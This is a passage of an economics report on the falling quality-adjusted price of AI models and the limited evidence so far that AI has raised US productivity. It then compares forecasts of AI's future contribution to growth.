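A matched-model index, which tracks each model's own price, shows no change. The lowest price of a model that scores 60 falls by 90%. A hedonic index, which relates price to score across every model on sale, shows a smaller fall because model A is still sold at $10.

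In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) applied both methods to the posted prices of AI models from January 2025 to July 2026. The matched-model index fell 7% a year and the hedonic index about 40%. Nearly all companies keep a model's price the same and offer better value by releasing better models, as Intel did with its chips. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found the same pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most developers. They estimate that the quality-adjusted price fell about 70% a year, entirely because new models arrived.

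*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) also used OpenRouter prices but tracked only the cheapest model in each of several quality tiers. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, so he is not neutral.) The price per token fell 35-fold, or 97%, a year. But models' answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the same question took more tokens. The price of an answer therefore fell by a factor of 35 divided by 2.2, which is about 16-fold, or 94%, a year.

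| Estimate | What the researchers priced | Years | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey | Answers from the cheapest model in each quality tier | 2023–2025 | 94% (16-fold) |
| Roodman and Bye | The cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 2023–2026 | 92% (13-fold) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark on the best-value models | 2024–2025 | 80–90% (5- to 10-fold) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models on one marketplace, adjusted for quality | 2024–2026 | 70% (3.3-fold) |
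| Zhu | All models with posted prices, adjusted for quality | 2025–2026 | 40% (1.7-fold) |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Launch prices of leading models, adjusted for quality | 2023–2026 | 38.5% (1.6-fold) |

The top three rows track the lowest prices, and the bottom three track something closer to the whole market, which explains most of the gap. Pricing tokens instead of answers also matters a lot, because newer "reasoning" models use more tokens per answer, writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they reply. An earlier Epoch AI study estimated that the price per token for a fixed score fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, the same range that the Council of Economic Advisers reports. Gundlach and colleagues give the switch from pricing tokens to pricing whole benchmarks as one reason their figures are so much lower. They also used nearly ten times as many models and left out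 the very early years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

The last row is low partly because of how Bontadini and colleagues adjust for quality. They divide each model's price by its score on a capability index. GPT-5 scores about 1.75 times as high as GPT-4, so they treat a GPT-5 token as worth 1.75 GPT-4 tokens. This method doesn't account for buyers who only need GPT-4's level of performance and can get it from a far cheaper model. They also left DeepSeek R1 out of the trend because its very low price was a newcomer's strategy for entering the market. With only 19 models in the calculation, the true fall could be anywhere from 14% to 56% a year.

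The price of what companies actually buy is the best measure for a country's output. A 13-fold fall in the cost of GPT-4-level answers raises output very little if hardly anyone still wants them. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model loses half its share of revenue on OpenRouter within 12 weeks, mainly to newer models from rivals. Buyers there can switch more easily than most companies, but this still suggests that many people spend the savings on better AI rather than paying less for the old quality. The middle and bottom rows of the table are therefore probably a better guide to growth than the top ones.

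The fall in prices may also have paused, since Zhu's quality-adjusted index did not fall between January and July 2026. But the margin of error is wide, and half of the total fall happened in two months, so seven flat months could easily be the gap between two important releases.

### Chips, methods and competition

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in price into three sources by comparing ordinary commercial models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies offer the same open-weight model, so they have to charge close to what it costs them.

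1. They measured how fast the price for a given score fell among the best-value open-weight models. For the science exam, it was 4.6-fold a year.
2. The cost of a given amount of AI computing fell about 30% a year, or 1.4-fold. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 leaves about 3.2, which they attribute to better methods.
3. The price for a given score fell 5.3-fold a year among all the best-value models. They attribute the difference between 5.3 and 4.6 to competition, which forced companies with exclusive models to accept lower profits.

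The same steps for a set of competition math problems give this comparison:

| Source of the yearly fall in price | Science exam | Competition math |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better methods | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| More competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All three multiplied together | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

Better methods let smaller models match older, larger ones. In one method, distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. Many developers also divide a model into parts, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues found that such designs offered the best value at high scores, while conventional designs were still cheapest at low ones.

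The threefold figure for algorithmic progress matches an earlier estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, of how fast the computing needed to *train* a model of given quality falls. But like total factor productivity, it is a residual, so any price drop not due to better chips counts as algorithmic progress, even if it comes from thinner profits at the companies that host open-weight models. The estimate for the science exam is uncertain, from 1.5- to 6.8-fold. Across all open-weight models, not just the best-value ones, the price for a given science score barely fell. Gundlach and colleagues think many developers were trying to improve something else, such as speed.

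Chips have improved about as fast as Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, so the price of a given amount of computing has fallen about 33% a year. Ordinary processors became cheaper at nearly the same rate between 2000 and 2005. AI chip performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

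The fall in AI's price therefore depends much less on hardware than the fall in the price of earlier computing did. If methods stopped improving and nothing else changed, the price of AI would fall by about a third a year.

### Are investors paying part of the bill?

AI companies have raised enormous sums and may be using some of that money to sell AI below cost. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's post suggested that the price curve would be much flatter if it included the companies' losses.

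Subsidies can explain only a small part of the fall in prices, because a subsidy has to keep growing to keep lowering a price. If every company had charged the full cost in 2023 and now charged a tenth of it, that would explain a 10-fold fall over three years. At 13-fold a year, prices fall about 2,200-fold in that time. Prices also fell quickly for open-weight models, and a company that only hosts someone else's model has little reason to lose money on it.

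Korinek and McKelvey cite a finding that AI companies earn positive but modest gross margins on inference. Gross margins leave out the cost of developing the next model, so a company can profit from every answer it sells and still lose money overall. They assume, for lack of better data, that companies split their computing about equally between serving users and developing models. If so, charging users for both would roughly double the price, which would undo only about three months of the fall in price that Roodman and Bye measured.

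### A benchmark is not a job

The more serious objection is that people pay for finished work, not benchmark scores. Another reader of the same post pointed out that the AI is only part of the cost of a job. Somebody also has to build the software around it, rerun it when it fails, and check the result before it affects anything important.

Suppose a lawyer uses AI to draft contracts. Each draft costs $1, and the lawyer, who charges $100 an hour, spends half an hour checking it. If every draft is usable, a finished contract costs $51. Making the AI 13 times cheaper lowers this to $50.08, a saving of less than 2%.

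If only half of the drafts are usable, the lawyer has to check two drafts for each finished contract, which then costs $102. A model that gets 90% of drafts right would cut this to about $57, even at the same price per draft. For jobs like this one, a more reliable AI is worth far more than a cheaper one. The saving is large only if the lawyer can stop checking, either because the AI is reliable enough or because something cheaper than a lawyer can do the checking.

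Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen. This is weak evidence that the price did not fall, because the figures for how many tokens each model used came from a single round of measurements in mid-2026. Roodman and Bye count the cost of whole answers, but only on tests that a computer can grade cheaply.

Benchmarks can also exaggerate how much a model has improved. If the questions have leaked into its training data, a model can score well without being more useful. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, and six showed signs consistent with such leaks. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models. But under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error, it cut the estimated gain in capability by about half, which also made the estimated fall in the quality-adjusted price smaller. Under the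 third, the effect was smaller and could have been zero. So we can be fairly sure which models are better but much less sure how much better they are, and a price index depends on the size of the improvement.

### Cheaper answers, bigger bills

A given level of AI performance costs less each year, but the best performance available costs more. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. Newer models are larger and generate more tokens for each question. If the price of inference falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the cost of the best available score rises 10-fold. On the science exam, roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per question.

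Training costs for leading language models are also rising, by 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The computing used in each training run has grown even faster, 5-fold a year since 2020. If costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $4.3 billion in three years. Smaller transistors, by contrast, gave chip buyers a better product for about the same money.

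Developers also have little time to earn this money back. Zhang and colleagues report that a leading model's share of marketplace revenue falls 96% in its first year and that developers typically withdraw a model after 16 months, whereas US statisticians usually assume that software lasts three to five years. Revenue from models that stay on sale holds up because the market is growing so fast. In a typical leading model's first year, the marketplace's total revenue grew about 12-fold, so a model still on sale at the end of the year earned nearly as much as before from a much smaller share. If the market stopped growing, that revenue would fall sharply.

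So far customers have increased their use by much more than prices have fallen. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, reports the consulting firm Bain's estimate that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number customers used rose 450%. Use therefore grew to 5.5 times its earlier level and spending to about 2.75 times. If the lower price were the only cause, the elasticity would be about 2.5, a strong rebound effect. But models also improved and more companies started using them, so the true elasticity must be lower. The ride company Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then reportedly limited each employee to $1,500 a month.

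The suppliers' spending is growing just as quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. That is still less than 1% of US GDP, so its weight in the growth accounts is small, but the weight is rising while the share of income paid to computers in general has been falling.

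### The AI island

Most of this activity is hard to see in GDP figures. AI spending is spread across many industries, including cloud computing, software and professional services, and statisticians don't add it up separately. Most AI, like most chips, goes into other products, and GDP counts only the final ones. A law firm's purchase of $1 million of AI raises total output only if the firm gives more or better advice, or needs fewer other resources to give it.

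Korinek and McKelvey propose a separate "AI GDP". They imagine all AI data centers and laboratories on an island that trades with the rest of the country. The island sells answers and invests in new models, and it buys electricity and labor from the mainland. For 2025 they add up $164 billion of AI services and $110 billion of computing for model development, then subtract about $23 billion for power and staff. The result is about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of the US airline industry. Several of these inputs are rough guesses, especially the assumption that computing is split equally between serving users and developing models.

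Their inflation-adjusted figures are much higher. Spending on inference grew about 2.4-fold a year while the price of each answer fell 16-fold a year, so the quantity of inference grew about 39-fold a year. Overall, real AI GDP grew about 2,600% a year. At 2023 prices, AI output in 2025 would be worth $31 trillion, about as much as US GDP.

That comparison shows the limits of the method, because nobody would have bought so much AI at 2023 prices and people use much of it for tasks that are worth very little. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that better benchmark scores may not mean equal gains in economic value. They calculate that US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed straight into final products. They present this as an upper limit and do not claim that GDP is missing nearly that much today.

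Official price indexes would miss most of the quality gains. Zhu notes that the BLS uses matched models to track software in the consumer price index. Suppose spending on AI doubles in a year. Statisticians would record that people bought 2.2 times as much AI if they used a matched-model price that falls 7%, but 3.3 times as much if they used Zhu's quality-adjusted price, which falls 40%.

### Two signs of AI spreading

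Bontadini and colleagues suggest watching two numbers to find out whether AI is spreading through the economy. The first is the rental price of AI capital, which is what a company pays to use a fixed amount of AI for a year. They estimate that this price falls 38.5% a year, as the table shows. The second is the share of income that goes to AI capital. If that share rises while the price falls, the elasticity of substitution is probably above one, and if both fall, it is probably below one.

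Cloud computing distorts the income share. Suppose an insurer has sales of $10 million and buys $2 million of supplies, so it adds $8 million to GDP, of which its own servers earn $1 million. If it scraps the servers and rents AI online for $1 million a year instead, it adds only $7 million, and the cloud company adds as much as $1 million more. The country's output is the same, but the official figures show an insurance industry with less computing than before and a cloud industry with more. The latest international accounting rules correct this for some long-term contracts, but not for companies that pay by the token.

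Statisticians don't report AI capital separately, so Bontadini and colleagues measured the income share of all digital capital in US businesses. That share has risen since 2017, driven by software and by research on software and AI. Most of the rise was in industries that produce software. In other industries the share rose only slightly until the researchers added what companies pay for cloud services, which raised it noticeably. They could not separate AI from ordinary cloud computing, so some of this increase is unrelated to AI.

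They also estimated how readily companies in 12 countries replaced one input with another between 1998 and 2019. The elasticity of substitution was about 0.4 between software and all other inputs, and about 0.8 between all IT and other inputs. In a projection based on related estimates, IT prices fall 10% a year, IT's share of costs drops to zero within 30 years, and labor's share rises. But these data predate companies' use of language models. If the income share of digital capital outside the software industry keeps rising while AI gets cheaper, the old elasticities are probably too low for AI.

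## Has AI raised productivity yet?

AI has probably raised US productivity a little. Productivity growth has picked up, but the official figures can't yet separate AI's effect from that of ordinary software, heavy spending on equipment and a busy economy.

The latest figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8. In US businesses outside farming, output per hour was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The recent rate is about the same as the 2.2% average since 1947 and well below that of the 1995–2004 boom.

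Productivity figures change considerably after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate, in November's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 percentage points lower than the later figure because government statisticians had undercounted output. In March, the bureau had also lowered its count of hours worked between spring 2024 and autumn 2025. It left output unchanged, so measured productivity rose.

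The count of hours worked may be too low. Many employers include unauthorized immigrants when they report their headcount. But The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* explains that the bureau corrects those reports against state unemployment insurance records, which leave these workers out. If the share of hours missing from the records rose by one percentage point over two years, measured productivity growth would be about half a point a year too high. Nobody knows whether the error is close to that large.

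### Better methods or busier workers?

Output per hour can rise without any new technology. A restaurant that serves 10% more customers on a busy night, with the same cooks and ovens, has 10% higher output per hour. Economists call this a rise in utilization, which is how hard companies run their workers and machines. The San Francisco Fed's quarterly series on total factor productivity (TFP) estimates changes in utilization and removes their effect.

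| Growth, % a year | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | All four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 4.55 | 2.33 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 2.0 |
| TFP | 3.52 | 1.02 | 0.18 | −0.34 | 1.1 |
| Utilization | 1.16 | 0.72 | 2.32 | 1.85 | 1.5 |
| TFP adjusted for utilization | 2.35 | 0.30 | −2.13 | −2.19 | −0.4 |

By this measure, American businesses produced more in the year to mid-2026 because they had more equipment and used everything more intensively. The part of output that might reflect better methods shrank slightly.

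The economist Carl Frey uses an earlier edition of this series to argue that nothing big is happening. He writes that labor productivity grew just 0.2% in a year, after removing the effect of running people and machines harder. That figure is almost certainly adjusted TFP, because the San Francisco Fed lists labor productivity separately, does not adjust it for utilization, and shows it growing about ten times as fast. Workers were therefore producing more per hour, but mostly for reasons other than better methods. Frey's point about weak technological gains still holds, since the newer adjusted TFP figure is even lower.

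Productivity growth looks a little better over a longer period. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, finds that output per hour in US businesses grew 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, up from 1.5% between 2005 and 2022. More capital and higher utilization together contributed 1.3 points of the 2.5, nearly double their earlier contribution. TFP growth rose only from 0.5% to 0.7% a year, compared with 2% from 1996 to 2004.

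Other economists reach similar conclusions. Axios reports that Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, finds that companies are getting more out of the capital they already have, and that AI is not yet the main reason. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for either hours or utilization.

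These adjustments are rough, because adjusted TFP went from growing more than 2% a year to shrinking more than 2% a year within three quarters, and companies' methods surely did not change that fast. Companies may also be putting a lot of unrecorded work into learning to use AI, which would lower measured TFP for a while (the J-curve). So the adjusted figures are good evidence against a large gain so far, but weak evidence against a small one.

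### Building data centers is not the same as using them

AI affects output in two ways, and news reports often confuse them. Company spending on data centers, chips and software counts toward GDP as soon as it happens. Later, people may use those data centers to produce more per hour. *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (Schneider, 2026) reports on a November speech by Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve. He said the buildout is already raising demand and inflation, while productivity gains could come only later, and he gave no date for them.

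The major AI firms made roughly $300 billion in capital investments in 2025, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026). But the effect on GDP growth depends on how much spending rises from one year to the next. If AI investment in a $30 trillion economy rises from $200 billion to $300 billion, the extra $100 billion adds about 0.33 percentage points to growth that year. If investment then stays at $300 billion, it adds nothing to growth the next year.

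Imports make the effect smaller. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians add up all spending and subtract imports. If $60 billion of the extra $100 billion pays for servers made in Asia, American output rises by only $40 billion, and the contribution to growth falls from 0.33 percentage points to 0.13.

Economists can only estimate how much AI spending adds to GDP growth. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) add up spending on software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade in computers and parts. They find that these categories contributed meaningfully to GDP growth from the start of 2025 through early 2026. The net contribution varied a lot, and in quarters when imports jumped, they offset much of the investment. The categories also include items with little connection to AI, such as ordinary office computers.

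The spending does not raise output per hour by itself either. Building a data center adds to output, but it also adds the hours that electricians and builders work. Productivity rises only if those workers produce more per hour than average, or once the finished data center helps other people work faster. Importing the servers reduces the boost to GDP today but not the possible later gain in productivity, because a law firm in Ohio gets the same help from a chip made in Taiwan as from one made in Arizona.

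### How much of the pickup is due to AI?

Carollo and colleagues, staff economists at the Federal Reserve Board, conclude that the recent pickup in productivity mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June 2026 and found that businesses were adopting AI quickly but that most still used it lightly or not at all. They nonetheless think large and lasting effects are likely.

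Their dating is reasonable. The bureau's growth rate since the end of 2019 (2.3%) is close to Li's rate since early 2023 (2.5%). The two rates cover slightly different sets of businesses, and the pandemic distorted the early years. Still, if generative AI had transformed productivity after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the two rates should differ more.

Bontadini and colleagues seem at first to disagree. They cite their forthcoming estimate that making and using software accounts for about half of US labor productivity growth and about half of its acceleration after 2017. Software-producing industries supplied more than 40% of the acceleration in total factor productivity (TFP) growth, though they make up only about 6% of the nonfarm economy.

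These findings are compatible. The acceleration began around 2017, five years before ChatGPT, when companies were moving to cloud computing and buying more software of every kind. Software can therefore explain much of the pickup even though generative AI explains little of it. The estimate is better evidence that cheaper computing raises growth than it is for any claim about AI. It also shows that the gains are narrow, because much of the improvement took place within the software industry itself.

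More recent signs of AI's effect on productivity may be appearing in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, reports that output per worker there grew 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy. The sector's growth was about six points above its own average of 7.68% a year since 2010.

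Six points of growth in the information sector would add nearly 0.4 points to national growth, because the sector produces 6% of the country's output, though it employs only 1.8% of workers. But a data center employs few people and rents out very expensive machines. As companies fill new data centers with servers, the sector's output per worker jumps, whether or not the customers renting those servers get anything done faster. The figure therefore combines gains from selling AI with any gains from using it.

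Comparisons across industries are less encouraging. Li looked at the industries where the most companies use AI and found that professional services now contributes more to productivity growth than it did from 2006 to 2019, but information, finance and education did not, at least through 2025. Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity is growing faster in the most exposed group, but that was already true before generative AI.

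Highfill and Samuels (2026), economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, report more positive results in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, they estimate that AI raises productivity and lets industries use fewer inputs. The results became less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread. Because that date is disputed, the estimates are limited evidence that AI has raised productivity.

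Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). By his calculation, labor productivity has grown 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, or about 14% altogether, so AI would account for roughly one-thirtieth of the growth. If all of AI's contribution came after the start of 2023, it would be about 0.15 points a year, half the size of the bureau's latest revision to a single year's growth.

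The same article quotes a more negative view from Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD. He finds that TFP did not drive labor productivity growth in 2024 and 2025, and that TFP has fallen in 2026. The two economists mostly agree about the past and differ mainly in how much they expect from companies that have barely started using AI.

### What happens when people use it

Experiments with individual workers have found much larger effects than the national figures, though not always in the same direction.

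In the best-known study of people at work, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. It did so in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had the assistant with those who didn't have it yet. Frey reports that the assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average, with much larger gains for novices and little for the most experienced agents. It seems to have passed on the habits of good agents to new ones. It was also easy to see whether a reply had solved the customer's problem.

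Cui and colleagues combined three experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave a coding assistant to randomly chosen programmers. Among the nearly 5,000 programmers in the experiments, those with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way.

The research group METR found the opposite in a smaller trial. It recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, largely because they spent time writing prompts, waiting, and correcting its output. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

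All three studies used tools that are now old. The customer-support assistant predates ChatGPT, and METR ran its trial in early 2025, before coding tools could reliably finish long tasks alone. METR's follow-up work in early 2026 pointed toward a speedup, but by then many programmers refused to do tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects programmers' speed today, though the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

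Studies of whole workplaces have mostly found little. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. People who used chatbots said they saved about 3% of their time. The records showed no effect on earnings or hours, and the data were good enough to rule out changes of more than a percent or two. (Pay isn't the same as output, so an employer could have kept a gain that this study would miss.)

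In a study published in 2026, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had changed neither productivity nor employment at their companies over the previous three years.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical US firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that AI use is widespread but shallow. The executives reported gains, and expected bigger ones in finance and skilled services. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and extra demand, and less from cutting costs. But the reported gains were larger than any the researchers could find in measures such as company revenue. Fortune reports that the researchers attributed this gap to "delayed output realizations", meaning that the extra sales will come later.

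That may be right, especially if companies are using AI to develop products they haven't launched yet. The METR trial suggests a simpler explanation, that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Later data can distinguish the two, because if the gains are delayed, revenue per worker at these companies should catch up with what the executives said.

### Why saved time can disappear

Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them writing code. An AI tool cuts the writing time by 25%, which saves three hours, but the programmer then spends an extra hour checking the AI's code. The 25% cut in writing time therefore saves two hours overall, or 5% of the week.

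The company may gain even less. Suppose a testing team has to check every new feature and can handle 20 a month. The programmers now finish 21, but customers still get 20. The company sells more only if it also speeds up testing. If the programmers spend the two hours they save on longer lunches, the statistics do not change, because salaried employees' recorded hours stay the same.

Soto and colleagues give this kind of bottleneck as one reason why experimental results and national figures differ. They also point out that statisticians often infer service companies' output from their revenue, so falling prices can distort the figures.

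Frey calls the time spent checking AI output a "verification tax". It is highest where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot. In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a bankruptcy filing that contained invented citations, which the opposing lawyers found before the firm did.

A rough calculation suggests that the national effect could be small. About 37% of American workers used generative AI in August 2025, according to *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026). If each of them saved the 3% of working time that Danish users reported, the country would save about 1.1% of its working hours. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, that would add less than 0.4 points a year to productivity growth, even if every saved hour went into producing something else. Furman's half a point in total would mean that a little under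 half of the saved time turned into output. Use has grown since August 2025 and the tools can do far more, so the same calculation for late 2026 would give a larger number.

### What the early years of computing would predict

AI will probably take less time to raise productivity than computers did. Companies began buying computers in the mid-1950s, and the productivity boom came about 40 years later. Nobody could have found an effect on national productivity after the first four years, so if AI followed the same path, it would be surprising if it had already raised growth noticeably. But companies had to buy their first computers and train people to run them, while a worker today can use AI on a laptop they already have. More than half of Americans had used generative AI within three years of ChatGPT's release.

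The mid-1990s, when companies already had computers and were connecting them to the internet, may be a better match. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of fast and slow productivity growth, then estimates the chance that the country is now in a fast one. At the end of 2025, the estimate was 57% based on labor productivity and 21% based on TFP.

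Neither number is convincing, but neither was the early evidence of the 1990s boom. From about mid-1996, labor productivity grew faster than TFP, as it has recently, because companies were buying equipment before they had learned to use it well. When the researchers ran their model on data only up to 1997, they could not be certain that a boom had begun, though one had.

CSIS rejects the comparison, saying the current data look nothing like those from the internet buildout. Adjusted TFP fell in the first two quarters of 2026, which supports its view. Labor productivity then grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest in six years. This pattern is consistent with an early boom, but also with heavy spending on equipment alone. The 1990s show only that weak early figures do not rule out a boom.

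Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said in a November speech that AI does not yet look as important as electrification (Daly 2026, *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum*). But her chart could not yet show an AI boom even if one had started, because it averages labor productivity growth over ten years, and most of even the latest ten-year period came before ChatGPT.

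### What would show a real change

The most useful single number is TFP growth adjusted for utilization. If it stayed near its 1996–2004 rate of 2% a year for two or three years, more equipment and busier workers could not explain the growth. One good quarter would mean little because the series varies so much from quarter to quarter.

Industries that use AI heavily should also pull further ahead of the others than they did before 2022. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for this widening gap, but warn that these industries might have grown differently even without AI. The evidence would be much stronger from banks, insurers and law firms than from companies that sell software or computing, because the sellers gain from the buildout even if their customers don't.

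Another test will come when AI investment stops rising and its direct contribution to GDP growth drops to about zero. If output per hour keeps growing quickly after that, the gains are coming from the use of AI.

Employment is a less reliable sign of productivity. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that companies exposed to AI are hiring fewer young people, while Highfill and Samuels associate AI with a shift toward younger workers. Mihov thinks some technology companies blame AI for layoffs that really correct for overhiring during the pandemic. Even if employment clearly fell in an exposed occupation, that would not show that productivity had risen unless the companies were producing at least as much as before.

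## Will AI repeat the past pattern, fall short of it or exceed it?

Byrne and colleagues' growth accounts imply that computing added about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth in US output per hour between 1974 and 2012. Forecasts for AI range from about a tenth of that to growth with no upper limit. Forecasters disagree about how much US work AI will take over and how much the remaining work will hold back output.

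### The same formula with different inputs

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) treats AI as a way to do existing tasks more cheaply and uses a version of Hulten's theorem to estimate the gain in total factor productivity (TFP). *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) puts its own inputs into the same formula. MIT Stone Center's web page *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets of inputs and lets readers try their own.

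| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that companies would profit from automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving on each | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% |
| All four multiplied: TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

In Acemoglu's calculation, companies automate 23% of the tasks behind 20% of GDP, or 4.6% of GDP. A 27% saving on those tasks would be 1.24% of GDP, but the saving applies only to labor costs, which are 53.5% of the tasks' value. That leaves 0.66% of GDP over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

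Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year over a decade. They assume that tasks making up 60% of GDP are exposed to AI and that half of these, or 30% of GDP, will be profitable to automate. A 40% saving in labor costs on those tasks would equal 12% of GDP if labor were the only cost. Adjusting for labor's actual share of costs, about 57%, reduces the total gain to 6.8%.

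The two forecasts differ tenfold, and no single input explains the gap. If Acemoglu used Aghion and Bunel's estimate that AI could affect 60% of tasks, his result would triple to 2%, still less than a third of theirs. Both forecasts date from 2024, before AI systems could finish long tasks on their own, so their inputs may now be too low.

AI should raise labor productivity, or output per hour, by more than TFP, because companies buy more equipment as they become more productive. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labor productivity growth, about one and a half times as much. At that ratio, Acemoglu's forecast implies that AI will add about 0.1 points a year to labor productivity growth, which would be hard to detect in the statistics. Aghion and Bunel's forecast implies about 1 point, very close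 to what computing added.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three more scenarios, which run to 2030, and attaches no probabilities to them. The Anthropic Institute, where Korinek works, published it.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
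| Gain in TFP by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows 15% a year. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. When they put the median answers into the same model, the result was close to the substantial scenario.

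*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to Acemoglu's formula more than to his inputs. The formula counts cheaper ways of doing today's tasks but leaves out AI's effect on research. The essay argues that productivity growth could double if more fields could advance by using a lot of computing. The objection is fair because Acemoglu draws a conclusion about AI's whole effect on the economy, but it matters less for a ten-year forecast if new ideas take longer than that to reach most companies.

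### Work that somebody has to check

Frey expects AI to fall short even of the brief computer boom because it does a different kind of work. Computers and the internet made it faster to calculate and to find, store and send information. They were also predictable. A spreadsheet did the arithmetic correctly even if someone entered a wrong number, and a search engine did not make up the pages it returned, even if they were useless.

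AI produces finished text or code, and its mistakes can look plausible. Frey points out that the people who check it need the same expertise that AI is supposed to replace. Checking therefore becomes a bottleneck that was largely absent from earlier digital tools.

In the formula, checking lowers both the average cost saving and the share of tasks worth automating. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a task by 40%, as Aghion and Bunel assume, but checking uses up half of that saving. Their forecast then falls from 6.8% to 3.4%, even if companies automate just as many tasks.

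Frey thinks two trends could make the problem worse. AI agents now change code, move money and file paperwork, so an error can do damage before anyone reads the output. Companies that use AI for first drafts may also hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, which would eventually leave them with fewer people able to check the AI's work. He expects audit trails, professional standards, insurance and court rules to help, but these change much more slowly than AI models.

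His argument is much stronger for law and medicine than for software. A programmer can run automatic tests on new code, and a mathematician can run a proof through a proof-checking program, at almost no cost. Employers also don't check everything their human staff do. If AI made fewer mistakes than a good employee on some task, employers could check a sample of its work and accept the rest.
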